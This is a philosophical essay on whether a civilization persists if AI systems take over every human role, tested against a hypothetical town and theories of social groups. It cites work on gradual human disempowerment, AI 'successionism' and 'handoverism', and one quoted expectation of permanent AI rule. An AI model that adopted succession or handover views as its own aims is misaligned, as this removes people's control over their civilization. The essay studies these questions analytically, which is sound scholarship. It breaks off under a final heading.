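# Whether a civilization survives when AI takes over its people's roles

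## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers and sociologists have long asked what makes a society the same one from century to century, since most societies outlast their original members. AI raises a new version of the question. Suppose AI systems take over the work of courts, firms, laboratories and governments while every human stays alive. Does the civilization those people belonged to still exist, or has a different one formed around them? The answer depends on what a society consists of, and a small invented example shows many possibilities.

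A hypothetical town has 1,000 residents and 400 posts, including a magistrate, a mayor, two bakers, eleven teachers and a night porter at the clinic. The other 600 residents hold no post. They are children, pensioners, people too ill to work and parents at home. The town can go through any of four changes.

- (a) Over several decades the residents die, and their children grow up and fill the 400 posts.
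- (b) The residents live on, and AI systems do the work of all 400 posts.
- (c) The residents live on, and the town abolishes the posts. It no longer has a magistrate, a school or a bakery.
- (d) The residents die out, leaving no children, and AI systems keep the posts running.

Case (a) happens to every town that lasts. In case (b), the handover, the members stay alive and the roles continue, but AI systems perform them. In case (c), the people remain but their roles do not, and case (d) is the reverse.

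A civilization is a large, long-lived society with its institutions, knowledge and culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* describes a society as more or less self-sufficient. Arguably, it must reproduce its own membership, have its own language and schooling, provide for itself, and be capable in principle of political independence. A town is not quite a society in this sense, let alone a civilization. Townspeople who close their bakery can buy bread in the next town, but a whole civilization has nowhere else to buy it, so case (c) is far harsher at full scale than the town example suggests.

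### What the town is made of

A role is a position in a group or institution, with its tasks, rights and duties, that different occupants can fill in turn. The post of magistrate is a role, and the woman who sits on the bench this year is its occupant. Roles depend on one another. The magistrate cannot hear a case until a constable has brought a charge, and the charge cannot be decided without a magistrate. A town's structure is its roles and the relations between them. An institution, such as the court or the school, is a lasting arrangement of roles and rules.

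The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds in passing the condition that an institution of this kind is a structure of roles "occupied by human persons". That fits every court and school in history. But if the condition were a strict requirement, it would decide case (d) in advance, because an organisation with no humans in it would not be an institution.

The role-holder is whoever others recognize as occupying a role, and the performer is whoever or whatever does its tasks. They are usually the same person, but when a minister signs a letter that a civil servant wrote, the minister is the role-holder and the civil servant is the performer. Case (b) therefore has two versions, which could produce identical judgments. In one, the magistrate keeps her title and signs judgments that an AI system has drafted. In the other, the town appoints the system as magistrate.

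A function is what a role or institution does within the larger society. Some theorists use the word to mean its effects, and others to mean its purpose. In most towns nobody needs to choose between these senses, but in case (d) the choice matters. The bakery still makes 900 loaves every morning and still exists to feed the town, but it no longer feeds anyone, so it has a function only in the sense of purpose.

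The 600 residents without posts call for two more words. A member is someone who belongs to the society, with or without an office or a job, so a newborn and a retired porter are both members. A beneficiary is someone for whose sake a role or institution operates. A traveller who breaks a leg on the high street is a beneficiary of the clinic without being a member of the town. Applied to the four cases, the terms come out like this:

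| Case | Members afterwards | Performers | Beneficiaries | The 400 roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Children take over | The children | 400 of the children | The children | Filled as before |
| (b) Handover | The original residents | AI systems | The original residents | Continue; who holds them is open |
| (c) Posts abolished | The original residents | Nobody in a post | The residents, if the work still gets done | Gone |
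| (d) Residents die out | None, unless AI systems can be members | AI systems | None, unless AI systems can benefit | Continue, if a role can outlast everyone it served |

In case (b), all 1,000 residents become what 600 of them already were, members and beneficiaries who perform no role. Nobody thinks people stop being members of the town when they retire. But the pensioners lived among 400 residents who did the work, and after the handover no resident does.

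### Groups that outlive their members, and members that outlive their group

The German sociologist Georg Simmel, in *The Persistence of Social Groups* (1898), pointed out that a group's survival is separate from its members' survival. Individuals can preserve themselves completely while their group weakens and falls apart. Conversely, people call a state or an army the same one that existed centuries ago, although "no single member of the original organization remains". Members can also outlive their group after a conquest. Simmel thought that if a conqueror enslaves a state's whole population, we speak of a changed civic group, even though the territory is the same and its people may still live there.

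Simmel also argued that a change like case (a) troubles nobody because the members are replaced gradually. He represented a group by five letters and replaced them one at a time with five others, so that each stage shares four letters with the stage before, but the last shares none with the first. If all the members changed at once, he wrote, one could hardly say that the group had kept its identity. He applied the same reasoning to a group's laws, customs and political forms, so it also bears on the handover, where the members stay and much else changes. On his account, it would matter whether AI systems took over the 400 posts in a weekend or over fifty years. But he thought that gradualness explains why we still regard the group as the same, not the replacement itself, and he warned against treating the word "gradual" as an explanation in general.

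Simmel's clearest examples are offices. Under the maxim "The king never dies", the person on the throne is only the vehicle of a kingship that passes on without a gap. Simmel also noted that an interval between rulers may hardly matter where the prince "reigns, but does not govern". Such a prince is the role-holder but not the performer, like the magistrate who signs what the AI system drafts.

He used "organs" to mean specialised bodies, such as courts and administrations, that take over work the members once did directly. His most useful remark for case (c) is that when an organ can't do its task, the work can go back to the members. A town that abolishes its magistrate loses the role but may keep the function, if the neighbours know how to settle quarrels by meeting in the square.

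Simmel's view does not support case (d). He held that ultimately only individuals exist, and that talk of the state as a unified entity is a convenience we need because the relations between people are too complex to trace one by one. In his view, nothing of a group would remain without its individuals. The groups in his examples outlived their members because new people kept joining.

### The same town, or a town worth having

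It is easy to confuse two questions about whether a town survives. The first is about numerical identity, which means being the same thing over time, not just a similar thing. A repainted bus is still the same bus, but another bus of the same model is a different one, however alike they look. This matters for a town because debts, treaties and promises bind the party that made them and do not automatically bind a lookalike. The second question is whether the things people valued in the town have survived.

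The answers can differ in either direction. In case (a), the children might drop the old dialect, cut down the orchards and sell the library. It would still be the town their parents lived in, though their parents would have hated it. In case (d), the AI systems might keep the library, extend its mathematics and ring the bells on feast days. That would preserve much of what the residents cared about, but it may no longer be their town.

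Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three things that could be lost: biological human survival, civilizational capacity (the organisation, technology and institutions that a society runs on) and meaningful human agency (people's practical ability to shape and revise the arrangements they live under). A handover could destroy agency while preserving the other two. They describe people who remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose influence over where their civilization goes. They add that delegation alone does not show this has happened, since people may keep the means to take decisions back. In the town, whether the residents had lost their agency would depend on whether they could still dismiss the AI magistrate.

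These distinctions measure what people have lost but don't answer the identity question, as case (d) shows. Sienicki and Sienicki count human extinction as an existential catastrophe, assuming that it would also end humanity's prospects. They say that anyone who wanted to count successors as carrying on those prospects would first have to define continuity.

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, dealt with the same difficulty by defining "human civilization" as any civilization that traces back to the current human population, including one led by robots that humans or their descendants built. By this definition, human civilization continues in case (d). They chose it for convenience, so that they could study the very distant future without repeatedly asking whether the civilization was still human. That is reasonable for forecasts over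 a million years, but it isn't an argument that the later civilization is the same one as ours. A civilization could trace back to ours without being the same civilization, just as a colony that breaks away traces back to its mother country but is a separate state.

### How the question arose for AI

In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) described something close to the handover. He suggested that as machines slowly displaced people at work, the general pattern of cities, nations, professions and firms need not change greatly, because machines "might fit into the social slots which humans had previously occupied". Humans might still choose the most abstract and high-level policies. He allowed that industries that raise and train human workers would give way to ones that design and build machines, and that if machines differed enough from people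 in cost and productivity, quite different arrangements might be more efficient and the old slots might disappear.

Hanson describes humans retiring in a scenario where the workers are brain emulations, which are computer models of particular scanned human brains. In that scenario, most ordinary humans live comfortably on investments in the emulations' economy. In his scenario with ordinary robots, people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

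Hanson's forecast is now dated. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come toward human level in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way, from which he extrapolated that ordinary robots would need two to four centuries to get there. By November 2026, *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026) reported that many circles in San Francisco thought AI systems able to improve themselves might be only months away. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he expected humanity to end up permanently ruled by an AI, with luck a benevolent one, and that he thought this much better than everyone dying. His view is one man's opinion, and the talk of months comes from one city.

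Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI replaces human labour and judgment piece by piece, people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden seizure of power.

Other writers ask whether such a change would be welcome. The blogger L Rudolf L, who opposes what he calls the ideology of succession, described it in September 2026 as the view that AI should replace humans, either entirely or at least as decision-makers. That description covers two positions. Control successionists want AI systems rather than humans to steer the future. The mild ones want little more than better government, because an AI administrator might be provably incorruptible, while the strong ones want AI systems to direct the world and individual lives as the systems themselves choose. Experiential successionists go further and think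 that AI could replace humans as the beings whose experience matters. They believe that a universe with no humans or other organic life, only AI systems that feel things, would have moral worth and might be better than a human future.

In the town, control successionism concerns the mayor, the magistrate and anyone else who makes decisions, and all 1,000 residents can survive it. An experiential successionist could be content with case (d), as long as the systems at work there have experiences. Neither position is a claim about identity, so someone could think case (d) an excellent outcome and still deny that the town had survived.

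Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label hides a third group. These people reject AI as an heir but want posthumans to take over from our species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves, merged with machines or uploaded to computers. For the town, that would be a fifth case, in which the residents become posthuman instead of dying. Whether the old members are still there would then depend on what makes someone the same person, which would need to be settled before any question about the town.

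The word "handover" also has a political use. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should give control to an all-powerful AI, which would then decide the future of the species. In case (b), "handover" describes only who does the work. It could involve thousands of separate systems, and the residents might keep final authority over every one of them.

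Theories of what a society is give two main accounts of what must last for a society to continue. On the roles view, a society continues if its structure of filled roles continues. On the people view, a society is its members, and it continues only if they or the members who succeed them continue.

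## Theories that locate a society in its roles

In *On the Concept of Function in Social Science* (1935), the British anthropologist Radcliffe-Brown compared a society to a living body to explain how societies last. A body constantly exchanges molecules and replaces its cells over the years, but the arrangement of the cells stays much the same. He called this set of relations the body's structure, and the body itself is the collection of cells that has this structure. In a tribe, the units are human beings, and the relations are those between father and son, buyer and seller, or ruler and subject. Births, deaths and migration change the units without destroying the structure.

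Radcliffe-Brown (1940), in *On Social Structure*, distinguished the actual relations between particular people, which can change from day to day, from the general form of those relations. Someone who revisits a stable village after ten years will find that many residents have died and some old friends have become enemies, but may still find nearly the same kinds of relations as before, as in case (a).

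He also distinguished an individual, meaning a biological organism, from a person, meaning the position a human being occupies in the structure, such as citizen, husband, bricklayer or voter. When a machine takes over the bricklaying, the individual is unharmed but the person changes, because he loses one of the relations that made him up. He is still a husband and a voter. Even a complete handover would leave much of the town's structure in place, since that structure includes kinship and every other relation between two people.

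Radcliffe-Brown's theory does not allow machines as units of a society. He called human beings the "essential units" of a tribe's structure. His wider definition of social phenomena, which covers beehives and a cat with her kittens, still requires individual organisms. An AI magistrate is neither human nor an organism, so he would have recognized only the defendant as a party to the relation between them. In case (d) no units remain, so on his account there is no society.

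He allowed for much more change. He wrote that a society can change its structural type without any break in continuity, whereas a pig does not become a hippopotamus. He thought that societies seldom die and that one in disorder usually struggles toward a new order. His example of an exception was an Australian tribe that white settlers had overwhelmed. On his account, the town could lose all 400 posts and still be the same society with a different structure. But he did not say how much a society must change before it becomes a different one.

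### Four ways for a society to end

In 1950 the anthropologist David Aberle and four colleagues listed four conditions that would end a society:

- its members die out or scatter;
- they become apathetic;
- they fall into a war of all against all;
- another society absorbs them.

Aberle and his colleagues defined a society as a group of human beings who share a self-sufficient system of action. The group must be able to outlast any individual and must recruit new members at least partly by sexual reproduction. A system of action is, roughly, the established ways in which the members deal with one another and their surroundings. Aberle and his colleagues located a society's identity in this system rather than in the particular people who take part in it.

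Their list is still partly about people, since it includes extinction. Absorption is about functions, because a conquered population may be alive and working, but its work is now part of another society's system. The other two conditions fall in between. Apathetic people exist but no longer do what the society needs, and people at war with all their neighbours are active but can't cooperate.

By this definition the town does not survive case (d), because AI systems are not human and do not reproduce sexually. Case (c) is not on the list. But Aberle and his colleagues counted assigning roles among the things every society must do, so a town without its 400 posts could last only if the residents found other ways to divide the work.

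The handover of roles to AI is harder to judge, because the theory assumes that a society's members do its work. Apathy is fatal to such a society because nobody ploughs the fields. If AI systems do the ploughing, the residents can lose all interest in common affairs and still eat, so apathy may no longer be dangerous. But if a society is a group of people who share a system of action, a population that no longer acts is no longer a society, even if AI systems feed it.

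Absorption raises a similar problem. After the handover, the residents depend on a system they no longer operate, much as a conquered people does. This would count as absorption if the AI systems are more like a second society than the town's own equipment.

### Luhmann's society without people

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whose main works appeared in the 1980s and 1990s, held that society consists of communications and contains no people. A communication, in his sense, combines information, an act of conveying it, and an understanding of the two as distinct. A raised hand is a communication if a neighbour takes it for a greeting, but not if the neighbour thinks the person is swatting a fly.

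In Luhmann's theory, each communication leads to others, as a charge leads to a plea and the plea to a hearing. Society is the whole network of communications that renews itself in this way, and human minds and bodies belong to its environment. Luhmann thought that communication and minds depend on each other, although neither is part of the other.

If Luhmann was right, the handover replaces nothing inside society. The court issues judgments, residents appeal against them, and one communication follows another as before. Even case (d) might count as survival, if AI systems can understand messages in the required sense. They already pass one test of this, which is whether the next reply treats the message as a message. But Luhmann also assumed that conscious minds surround the communication, and in case (d) there may be none.

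His reason for leaving people out concerned what sociology can study. HeAR argued that only what people say or write enters a conversation, not the thoughts themselves. That may be a good reason for a sociologist to study messages, but it doesn't show that residents mean a network of messages when they speak of their town.

### Why the Supreme Court may not be its justices

Philosophers came to similar views through a narrower puzzle about what a group is. In 2004, Gabriel Uzquiano argued against the simplest answer, that the US Supreme Court is its nine justices. *The Chief Supreme Court Justice* (López de Sa, 2007) sets out his argument and then disputes it.

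The Supreme Court ruled on Roe v. Wade 21 years before Stephen Breyer joined it in 1994. A set can't gain or lose members, so a set that includes Breyer always included him. The court therefore can't be the set of justices that includes him. The obvious fix is to say that "the Supreme Court" refers at each time to whoever is serving then, just as "the Chief Justice" refers to different people at different times.

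Uzquiano then supposed that the Senate appoints all the justices, and nobody else, to a Special Committee on Judicial Ethics. The court and the committee now have the same members, so on the repaired view they are the same thing. But the court can be in session while the committee is not, and only the court has the power to interpret the constitution. Since one thing can't both have a power and lack it, the court must be something other than the people who sit on it.

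López de Sa objected that the same reasoning would count one person as two. Suppose the committee elects the Chief Justice as its head. The Chief Justice and the committee's head then chair different sessions, under different rules and with different powers, but they are one person with two jobs. Perhaps the court and the committee are likewise nine people with two jobs. He did not explain how that would work, so he weakened Uzquiano's argument without showing that the court is its justices. Some philosophers still hold that a group just is its members.

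If Uzquiano is right that the same people can make up two different groups at once, then the survival of all 1,000 residents in cases (b) and (c) does not prove that the town still exists. The argument does not establish whether a court could exist without people, because both groups in it have human members throughout.

### Ritchie's realized structures

Katherine Ritchie proposed in 2013 that a court, a team or a committee is a structure that its members make real by filling it. She represents the structure as a diagram whose nodes are roles and whose lines are relations between them, such as the one between a pitcher and a catcher. A team comes into existence when people occupy the nodes and stand in the right relations, and it lasts as long as the occupants keep up those relations. Ritchie later allowed that a group can also survive changes in its structure, as Fine points out in *The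 Identity of Social Groups* (2020).

Under the 2013 version, the town continues in case (a) because its nodes stay filled. In case (c) nobody fills them, so the town ends as an organized group, though every resident is alive. Cases (b) and (d) depend on what can occupy a node. Ritchie said that members of organized groups choose to belong and have some kind of shared intention, so an AI system would have to be capable of both to fill one. Some structures may also require particular members, as Lasagni (2024) argues in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*.

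Suppose that AI systems do qualify, and that the town appoints them to its posts. On Ritchie's account, a group's members are the occupants of its nodes. If the town is the structure of its 400 posts, it still exists, but its members are now AI systems and the residents who held those posts no longer belong to it. The 600 residents without posts never belonged to it. To count everyone as a member, a theorist has to add nodes for residents, children, neighbours and patients. But humans keep those positions after the handover, and a theorist who adds them concedes that the town was always more than its posts.

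### Fine's embodiments

Fine thinks that groups are the same general sort of thing as tables and chairs, and he describes both with two operations, rigid embodiment and variable embodiment. A rigid embodiment consists of particular things in a particular relation. For example, the married couple John and Mary consists of those two people, married to each other. A variable embodiment takes the form of different rigid embodiments at different times. A family may consist of John and Mary one year, and of John, Mary and a baby the next. A principle belonging to the family determines what it consists of at each moment.

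We therefore can't tell whether the town survives a change without knowing its principle, which may allow its structure to change. Companies can survive absorbing other companies, and countries can survive revolutions. Fine imagines a society called the Inconstants, which has a policy of radically changing its structure every year and would cease to exist if it stopped. For the Inconstants, abolishing 400 posts might be one of these regular changes.

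A group can also have parts that are not people. All Souls College in Oxford consists of its fellows and its building. If all the fellows went on holiday to Corsica, the college would stay in Oxford, because only the building determines its location. AI systems could be parts of a town as its clinic and bridges are, whether or not they count as members.

People become important again when Fine asks what holds a group together. A chair holds together physically, but a social group normally does so largely because its members share the thought that this is our congregation, or our nation. Sometimes the rules make this explicit. If a university department's rules say that a committee lapses after a year unless the department agrees to keep it, the committee's survival depends on what people decide about it. After a handover, the residents can still think of the town as theirs. In case (d), nobody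 can think of it that way unless the AI systems do.

Because of this flexibility, the theory does little to settle disputes. One philosopher can assign the town a principle that requires human residents while another assigns one that requires only working posts, and both would be using the theory correctly. Their disagreement about the handover then becomes a disagreement about the principle.

### Pagano's functionalism

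Emilie Pagano (2023) argues that three conditions make a collection of individuals a group. The individuals must be an instance of a group kind, such as a court or a philosophy department. They must also serve the function that defines that kind, and do so within a particular social system.

Pagano defines "group kind" separately, because the definition would be circular if the term simply meant a kind of group. A group kind is a type of collection whose individuals realize roles that give them reasons to act as members. On a baseball team, for example, the pitcher throws to the catcher because that is a pitcher's job. People who happen to be wearing white T-shirts don't qualify, because being "members" isn't their reason for doing anything.

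Pagano takes the idea from functionalism, a theory of the mind. It holds that pain is whatever state has the right causes and effects, such as being caused by a pinch and causing a flinch. In humans, philosophers' standard example of such a state is the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres. An extraterrestrial with a different body might have something gunky that plays the same role, and functionalists would say that it is also in pain when it has that state. Philosophers call this possibility of the same mental state occurring in different materials multiple realization. Applied to the town, the theory suggests that a court is whatever performs the functions of a court, and that a change of material from neurons to computer chips need not matter.

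But the extraterrestrial only has the same kind of state as a human in pain, not that human's own pain. Likewise, multiple realization could show that the town has a court after the handover, but not that it is the same court as before. Pagano explains differently how one team survives a change of players. She says that new individuals fill the same roles in the same way, as when one human pitcher replaces another. Case (a) is like that, but the handover is closer to the extraterrestrial case because it brings in a new kind of performer.

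Pagano's conditions refer to individuals, not to human beings, so they don't seem to exclude AI systems. But they also refer to reasons, and that part is harder for an AI system to meet. A thermostat has a task and can do it badly, but it has no reason to act. If an AI magistrate also lacks reasons, it does not realize a role in the way that a group kind requires, however good its rulings are. The version of case (b) in which the human magistrate keeps her title avoids this problem, because she still has a reason to sign the judgments even if she no longer writes them.

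### Three meanings of function

A functionalist verdict also depends on what "function" means. Pagano takes it to mean causal effects, but says that a theorist could use purposes instead. Radcliffe-Brown took it to mean what an activity contributes to maintaining the social structure. In his sense, the function of a funeral is whatever it does to maintain the community, which the mourners may not have in mind.

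The town's school can keep its function in two of these senses and lose it in the third. Before the handover, its effect was that children learned to read, its purpose, for the people who founded it, was to educate the town's children, and it helped the structure survive by supplying future bakers, magistrates and teachers. Afterwards, AI teachers may teach reading better than the eleven human teachers did, so the school keeps its effect and its purpose. But it no longer helps to keep the 400 posts running, because no child will grow up to do the work of any of them.

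The custom might contribute in another way, for example by teaching residents enough to supervise the AI systems. Radcliffe-Brown would then have said that it had changed even if its form had not. He thought celibacy in the modern Catholic Church was a different practice from celibacy in the early Church because it had a different function.

The town's power station in case (d), like the bakery, has no residents left to serve, but it helps the system survive by keeping the other machines running. A theorist who cares about contributions to survival would call the power station a success and find something missing from the school in case (b). A theorist who cares about purposes would judge them the other way round. Radcliffe-Brown could not have counted the power station as a success, because he looked for an activity's function in its effects on individuals.

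None of these theorists ruled on cases (a) to (d), so the entries below are inferences from their definitions.

| Theory | What the occupants must be | (a) Children take over | (b) Handover | (c) Posts abolished | (d) Residents die out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radcliffe-Brown | Human beings | Continues | Continues, with a changed structure | Continues, with a changed structure | Ends |
| Aberle and colleagues | Human beings, recruited partly by reproduction | Continues | Depends on what counts as apathy and absorption | Ends unless other roles replace the posts | Ends |
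| Luhmann | No condition, since people are outside society | Continues | Continues | Continues while communication does | Depends on whether AI systems can understand |
| Uzquiano | Not specified | Continues | Open | Open | Open |
| Ritchie (2013) | Able to choose membership and share intentions | Continues | Continues if humans keep the roles or AI systems qualify | Ends | Continues only if AI systems qualify |
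| Fine | Whatever the group's principle requires | Continues on any ordinary principle | Depends on the principle | Depends on the principle | Depends on the principle |
| Pagano | Individuals with reasons to act as members | Continues | Continues if humans keep the roles or AI systems have such reasons | Ends | Continues only if AI systems have such reasons |

### From committees to civilizations

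Most of the examples in this philosophical work are courts, committees and baseball teams. Epstein (2017), in *What are social groups?*, argues that such highly organized groups are a minor variety of social group, and that philosophers are wrong to treat them as the model for the rest.

He gives counterexamples to each of Ritchie's conditions. The members of a legislature often work against one another, and on most theories of shared intention they don't share one. A slave plantation has a strict structure, but the enslaved workers did not choose to belong to it. Some organizations have several competing functions, and some continue after losing their only function.

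Epstein also rejects Ritchie's test of identity, under which two organized groups are the same if they have the same structure, with the same people in the same positions, at every time and in every possible situation. He thinks this is too weak for a corporate board, which owes its identity partly to the particular act that created it. It is stronger than necessary for a group that can't change its members, because the membership alone would settle which group it is. The test also sets no limit on change, so a group could rearrange itself completely from one moment to the next and still pass.

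He proposes instead taking one kind of group at a time and asking when it begins, what keeps it in existence, who makes it up and what would make two such groups the same. A group of street musicians ends when the playing stops for more than a few minutes. A standing faculty committee lasts until the faculty disbands it or the college closes, even if it does nothing useful for months. A capitalist social class lasts as long as the economy has the right structure. A handover to AI could affect each of these differently. For example, AI systems could join the committee only if the faculty elected them, whereas nobody elects the members of a class.

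A defender of the roles view can accept much of this, because courts, ministries, firms and laboratories do have defined posts, and they are the bodies whose work AI systems take over in the handover. Some of Epstein's counterexamples even make it easier for AI systems to fill roles. If a legislature can exist without shared intentions, an AI member need not be capable of them.

Epstein himself defines a social group as an entity constituted "by and only by people", so a committee with one AI member would not be a social group. But he also says that nations, universities, corporations and economies are not social groups, so his definition leaves open whether a nation needs people. The same goes for a civilization, which is more like a nation than a committee.

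His criticism is stronger against the roles view at this larger scale. A civilization contains families, languages, markets and friendships as well as courts, and there is no reason to expect them all to survive under the same conditions. AI teachers could keep a school going while a trade union dissolves because its members have no trade. The roles view might be right about both the school and the union, yet there might be no single answer about the civilization.

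Functionalism has a further difficulty. Pagano defines a group by what it does within a wider social system. A philosophy department, for example, is defined by what it does within its college, and the college by what it does within its university. She accepts that this series ends in a largest system, which is not part of any other. If a civilization is that system, it has no function in this sense. A functionalist can then say what its courts do for it, but can't explain in the same way what makes it the civilization it is.

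Even the largest system is hard to identify. Radcliffe-Brown observed in 1940 that social relations already stretched across the whole world without a clean break anywhere. He asked whether the British Empire was one society or several, and whether a Chinese village was a society or only a fragment of one. He did not think sociologists had really faced the problem.

A more recent paper, *What is a society?*, leaves roles out of its definition. It defines societies as groups, larger than an immediate family, that can endure for generations, whose individuals recognize one another as members and which control access to a physical space. The residents could still recognize one another as members after a handover, even if the town had abolished every post. They might lose control of access to the town, though. If AI systems guard the roads into it, the residents control access only as long as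 those systems follow their instructions.

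## Theories that locate a society in its people

When someone says the whole town came to a funeral, she means that the residents came. On the people view, a society literally consists of its people. Philosophers have developed this idea mainly for committees, courts and bands, and they disagree about how the members make up the group.

### Members as the group, or as its parts

In 2020 the philosophers Horden and López de Sa defended the plural view, on which a group just is its members. The phrase "Russell and Whitehead" refers to two philosophers at once, not to a third thing, the pair. On the plural view, "the committee" likewise refers to all its members at once, and the committee is nothing in addition to them.

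On these theories, the town is its 1,000 residents. The court, the bakery and the 400 posts are things the residents have or do, and all the residents are still there in cases (b) and (c).

In *Social Mereology*, Hawley defended a different account, on which a group is one large material object and its members are among its parts. (Mereology is the theory of parts and wholes.) This makes it easy to see how a single book group can fit into a kitchen, make enough noise to wake the baby and enjoy some prestige in the village.

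Critics reply that a part of a part is also a part. If Simon Le Bon is part of the band Duran Duran, then so is his nose. Hawley accepted this. She thought "eighteen" would be a better answer than "none" to the question of how many arms are parts of the US Supreme Court. Le Bon's nose is still not a member of the band, because membership requires more than being a part, and each group's rules or habits determine what else is required. She compared a group to a dog, whose organs and molecules are all parts of it, although only a physiologist can say which parts are organs. She also did not restrict membership to human beings, since a university department can be a member of a learned institute.

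Hawley also considered bodies such as universities, which seem to include buildings and equipment. She distinguished the object made up of all the university's people from a larger object made up of its people, buildings and equipment. Either could be what we mean by "the university", and she thought her framework would let philosophers discuss whether a group could start as people alone and take in other things later.

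The handover could be a change of this kind. Afterwards, "the town" might mean the 1,000 residents, or it might mean the residents and the AI systems that work for them. Both objects contain every resident, so the town survives case (b) on either reading. In case (d), the smaller object has lost all its parts, while the larger one still has its AI systems. Hawley's theory does not cover whether an object can outlast all its human parts; she left such questions to general theories of how material things persist.

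### Two objections

Most philosophers reject the plural view, and Pagano (2023) sets out the two arguments that persuade them. The first concerns change.

1. A group can have different members at different times.
2. If a group just is its members, it cannot have different members at different times, because different members would be a different group.
3. Therefore a group is not just its members.

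The second concerns groups that share all their members, such as the Supreme Court and Uzquiano's imaginary ethics committee.

1. Different groups can have exactly the same members at the same time.
2. If a group just is its members, then groups with the same members are one group.
3. Therefore a group is not just its members.

The argument from change does not affect Hawley's view. Lasagni attributes to approaches like hers the claim that a group persists if the same members form it, but Hawley explicitly declined to say that a group must keep its members. Dogs and mountains change their parts, and we still count a dog's cells as parts of the dog. The argument from shared members does affect her view, because she preferred to say that things with all the same parts are the same thing.

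### How far the plural view can allow for change

In reply to the argument from change, Horden and López de Sa say that a group's name refers at each time to whoever belongs to the group then, as it does on the repaired view that Uzquiano attacked. So we can truly say that the court has changed its members, even though no collection of people ever turns into another.

The plural view explains how people talk, but it does not identify a single thing that lasts. In case (a), "the town" refers first to the parents and decades later to their children, when none of the parents are left. That hardly matters for a book group, but it matters a good deal if the parents borrowed money to build a bridge, because the children will want to know why they should repay a loan that other people took out. Hanschmann's *The Metaphysics of Organized Social Groups* finds the plural view inadequate and treats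 organized groups as wholes whose make-up can vary.

A defender of the people view can answer that the children are the parents' successors, but she then needs a rule for who succeeds whom. For a court, the rule has to mention a role, because a person succeeds a retired justice by taking his seat. The rule for a society does not have to, because children become members by being born to members, newcomers become members when existing members admit them, and neither has to fill a vacant post. The people view is therefore more plausible for whole societies than for the courts and committees on which philosophers usually test it.

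### One group with two jobs

López de Sa suggested early on that the court and the committee are the same nine people with two jobs. He and Horden later explained why we still say different things about the two. They say that "the Supreme Court" sometimes refers to the role the nine people play rather than to the people, so someone who says that the court can interpret the constitution and the committee cannot is comparing two roles. They also say that a remark can be true but misleading. If somebody says that the ethics committee is in session while the justices are hearing an ordinary case, the remark is literally true on their view, but we object to it because it suggests that the nine are doing committee business.

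Hawley also compared such a group to one person who holds two offices. Her example was Boris Johnson, who was both Mayor of London and a member of Parliament for most of 2015. He answered questions in the London Assembly as mayor, not as an MP. She applied the comparison to two Massachusetts transport boards with identical members. In her view, if one board meets on Mondays and the other on Tuesdays, a single group meets as the first board on Mondays and as the second on Tuesdays.

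Richardson, in *Social Groups Are Concrete Material Particulars*, agrees that groups are material things but thinks these replies are incomplete. The sentence "The Supreme Court, which met on Monday, has the power to interpret the Constitution" must be about the justices, since a role cannot meet, and it credits them with the power. It also sounds true that the court has more powers than the committee, even when both have the same members. But if the court and the committee were both identical to those members, the court would have to have more powers than itself, which is impossible.

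Richardson's own explanation is psychological. We expect different conduct from the same nine people depending on which social norms we have in mind, and when the norms conflict we let one set dominate, which makes one group look like two. He predicts that the group will stop looking like two where neither set of norms is relevant. For example, if the justices beat some members of Congress at football, it sounds equally acceptable to say that the court won and that the committee won.

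The football match is inconclusive, because an opponent can say that nine individuals played and neither body did. But together the replies show that the plural view is not obviously false, since one person can hold two offices and no one has shown that nine people cannot do so jointly.

If the replies succeed, the residents cannot become a different group merely by changing what they do, and the town survives both (b) and (c). But by the same reasoning, some groups that seem to have gone still exist. Simmel's conquered population would be the same group as before, even with every member enslaved. So would the 1,000 residents if they emigrated to forty countries and never wrote to each other again. Horden and López de Sa could say that the emigrants still exist but are no longer a town, just as a magistrate who resigns still exists but is no longer a magistrate. That answer is sensible, but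 it means that people are a town only while they meet a further condition.

### What might hold the members together

Uzquiano later moved toward the people view, proposing in *Groups* that a group at any given time is nothing over and above its members as they meet a certain complex condition. A queue, for example, is some people standing in a certain arrangement, and it stops existing when they wander off, even though the people still exist. His proposal lies between the plural view and Ritchie's structures, because a group's existence depends on its members meeting the condition. The condition for a court might mention offices, while the condition for a society might be a bond between its members that has nothing to do with their jobs.

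One candidate is the members' sense that they belong together, as in the definition from *What is a society?* at the end of the previous section. *Identity groups, perceived group continuity, and schism* (2025), a commentary on that paper, stresses shared identification and also discusses people's perception that their group persists over time. Residents could keep both after AI takes over their roles. Their belief that the town goes on would help hold it together, although people can be wrong about their group's history.

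Philosophers of collective action describe a stronger bond. *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* (de Haan, 2023) sets out two versions of it, one of them Margaret Gilbert's. In hers, people form a group by jointly committing themselves to do something, with each openly expressing a readiness to take part. Each then owes it to the others to conform. If the commitment came from an agreement, nobody can normally cancel it alone, and it can remain in force after everyone has privately stopped wanting to carry on. Two people who agreed to walk to the next village, and who have both secretly lost interest, are still committed until they call it off together. By that standard, if the town's residents once committed themselves to living as one community, idleness would not dissolve the town, because the commitment would stand until they released each other from it.

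Raimo Tuomela's version depends more on what the members currently think. He gave each group an ethos, by which he meant its defining goals, values, beliefs, practices and norms, and he held that the members' collective commitment to this ethos keeps the group together. Without much commitment, he warned, a group risks "falling apart into an aggregate of independent actors". He then stated when a later group is largely the same as an earlier one:

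1. The later ethos comes from the earlier one by changes that preserve a family resemblance and that rest on collective acceptance.
2. The later group is a causal descendant of the earlier group.
3. The members of the later group collectively accept that both of these things are so.
4. They mutually believe that they accept it.

### Whether idle residents still meet Tuomela's conditions

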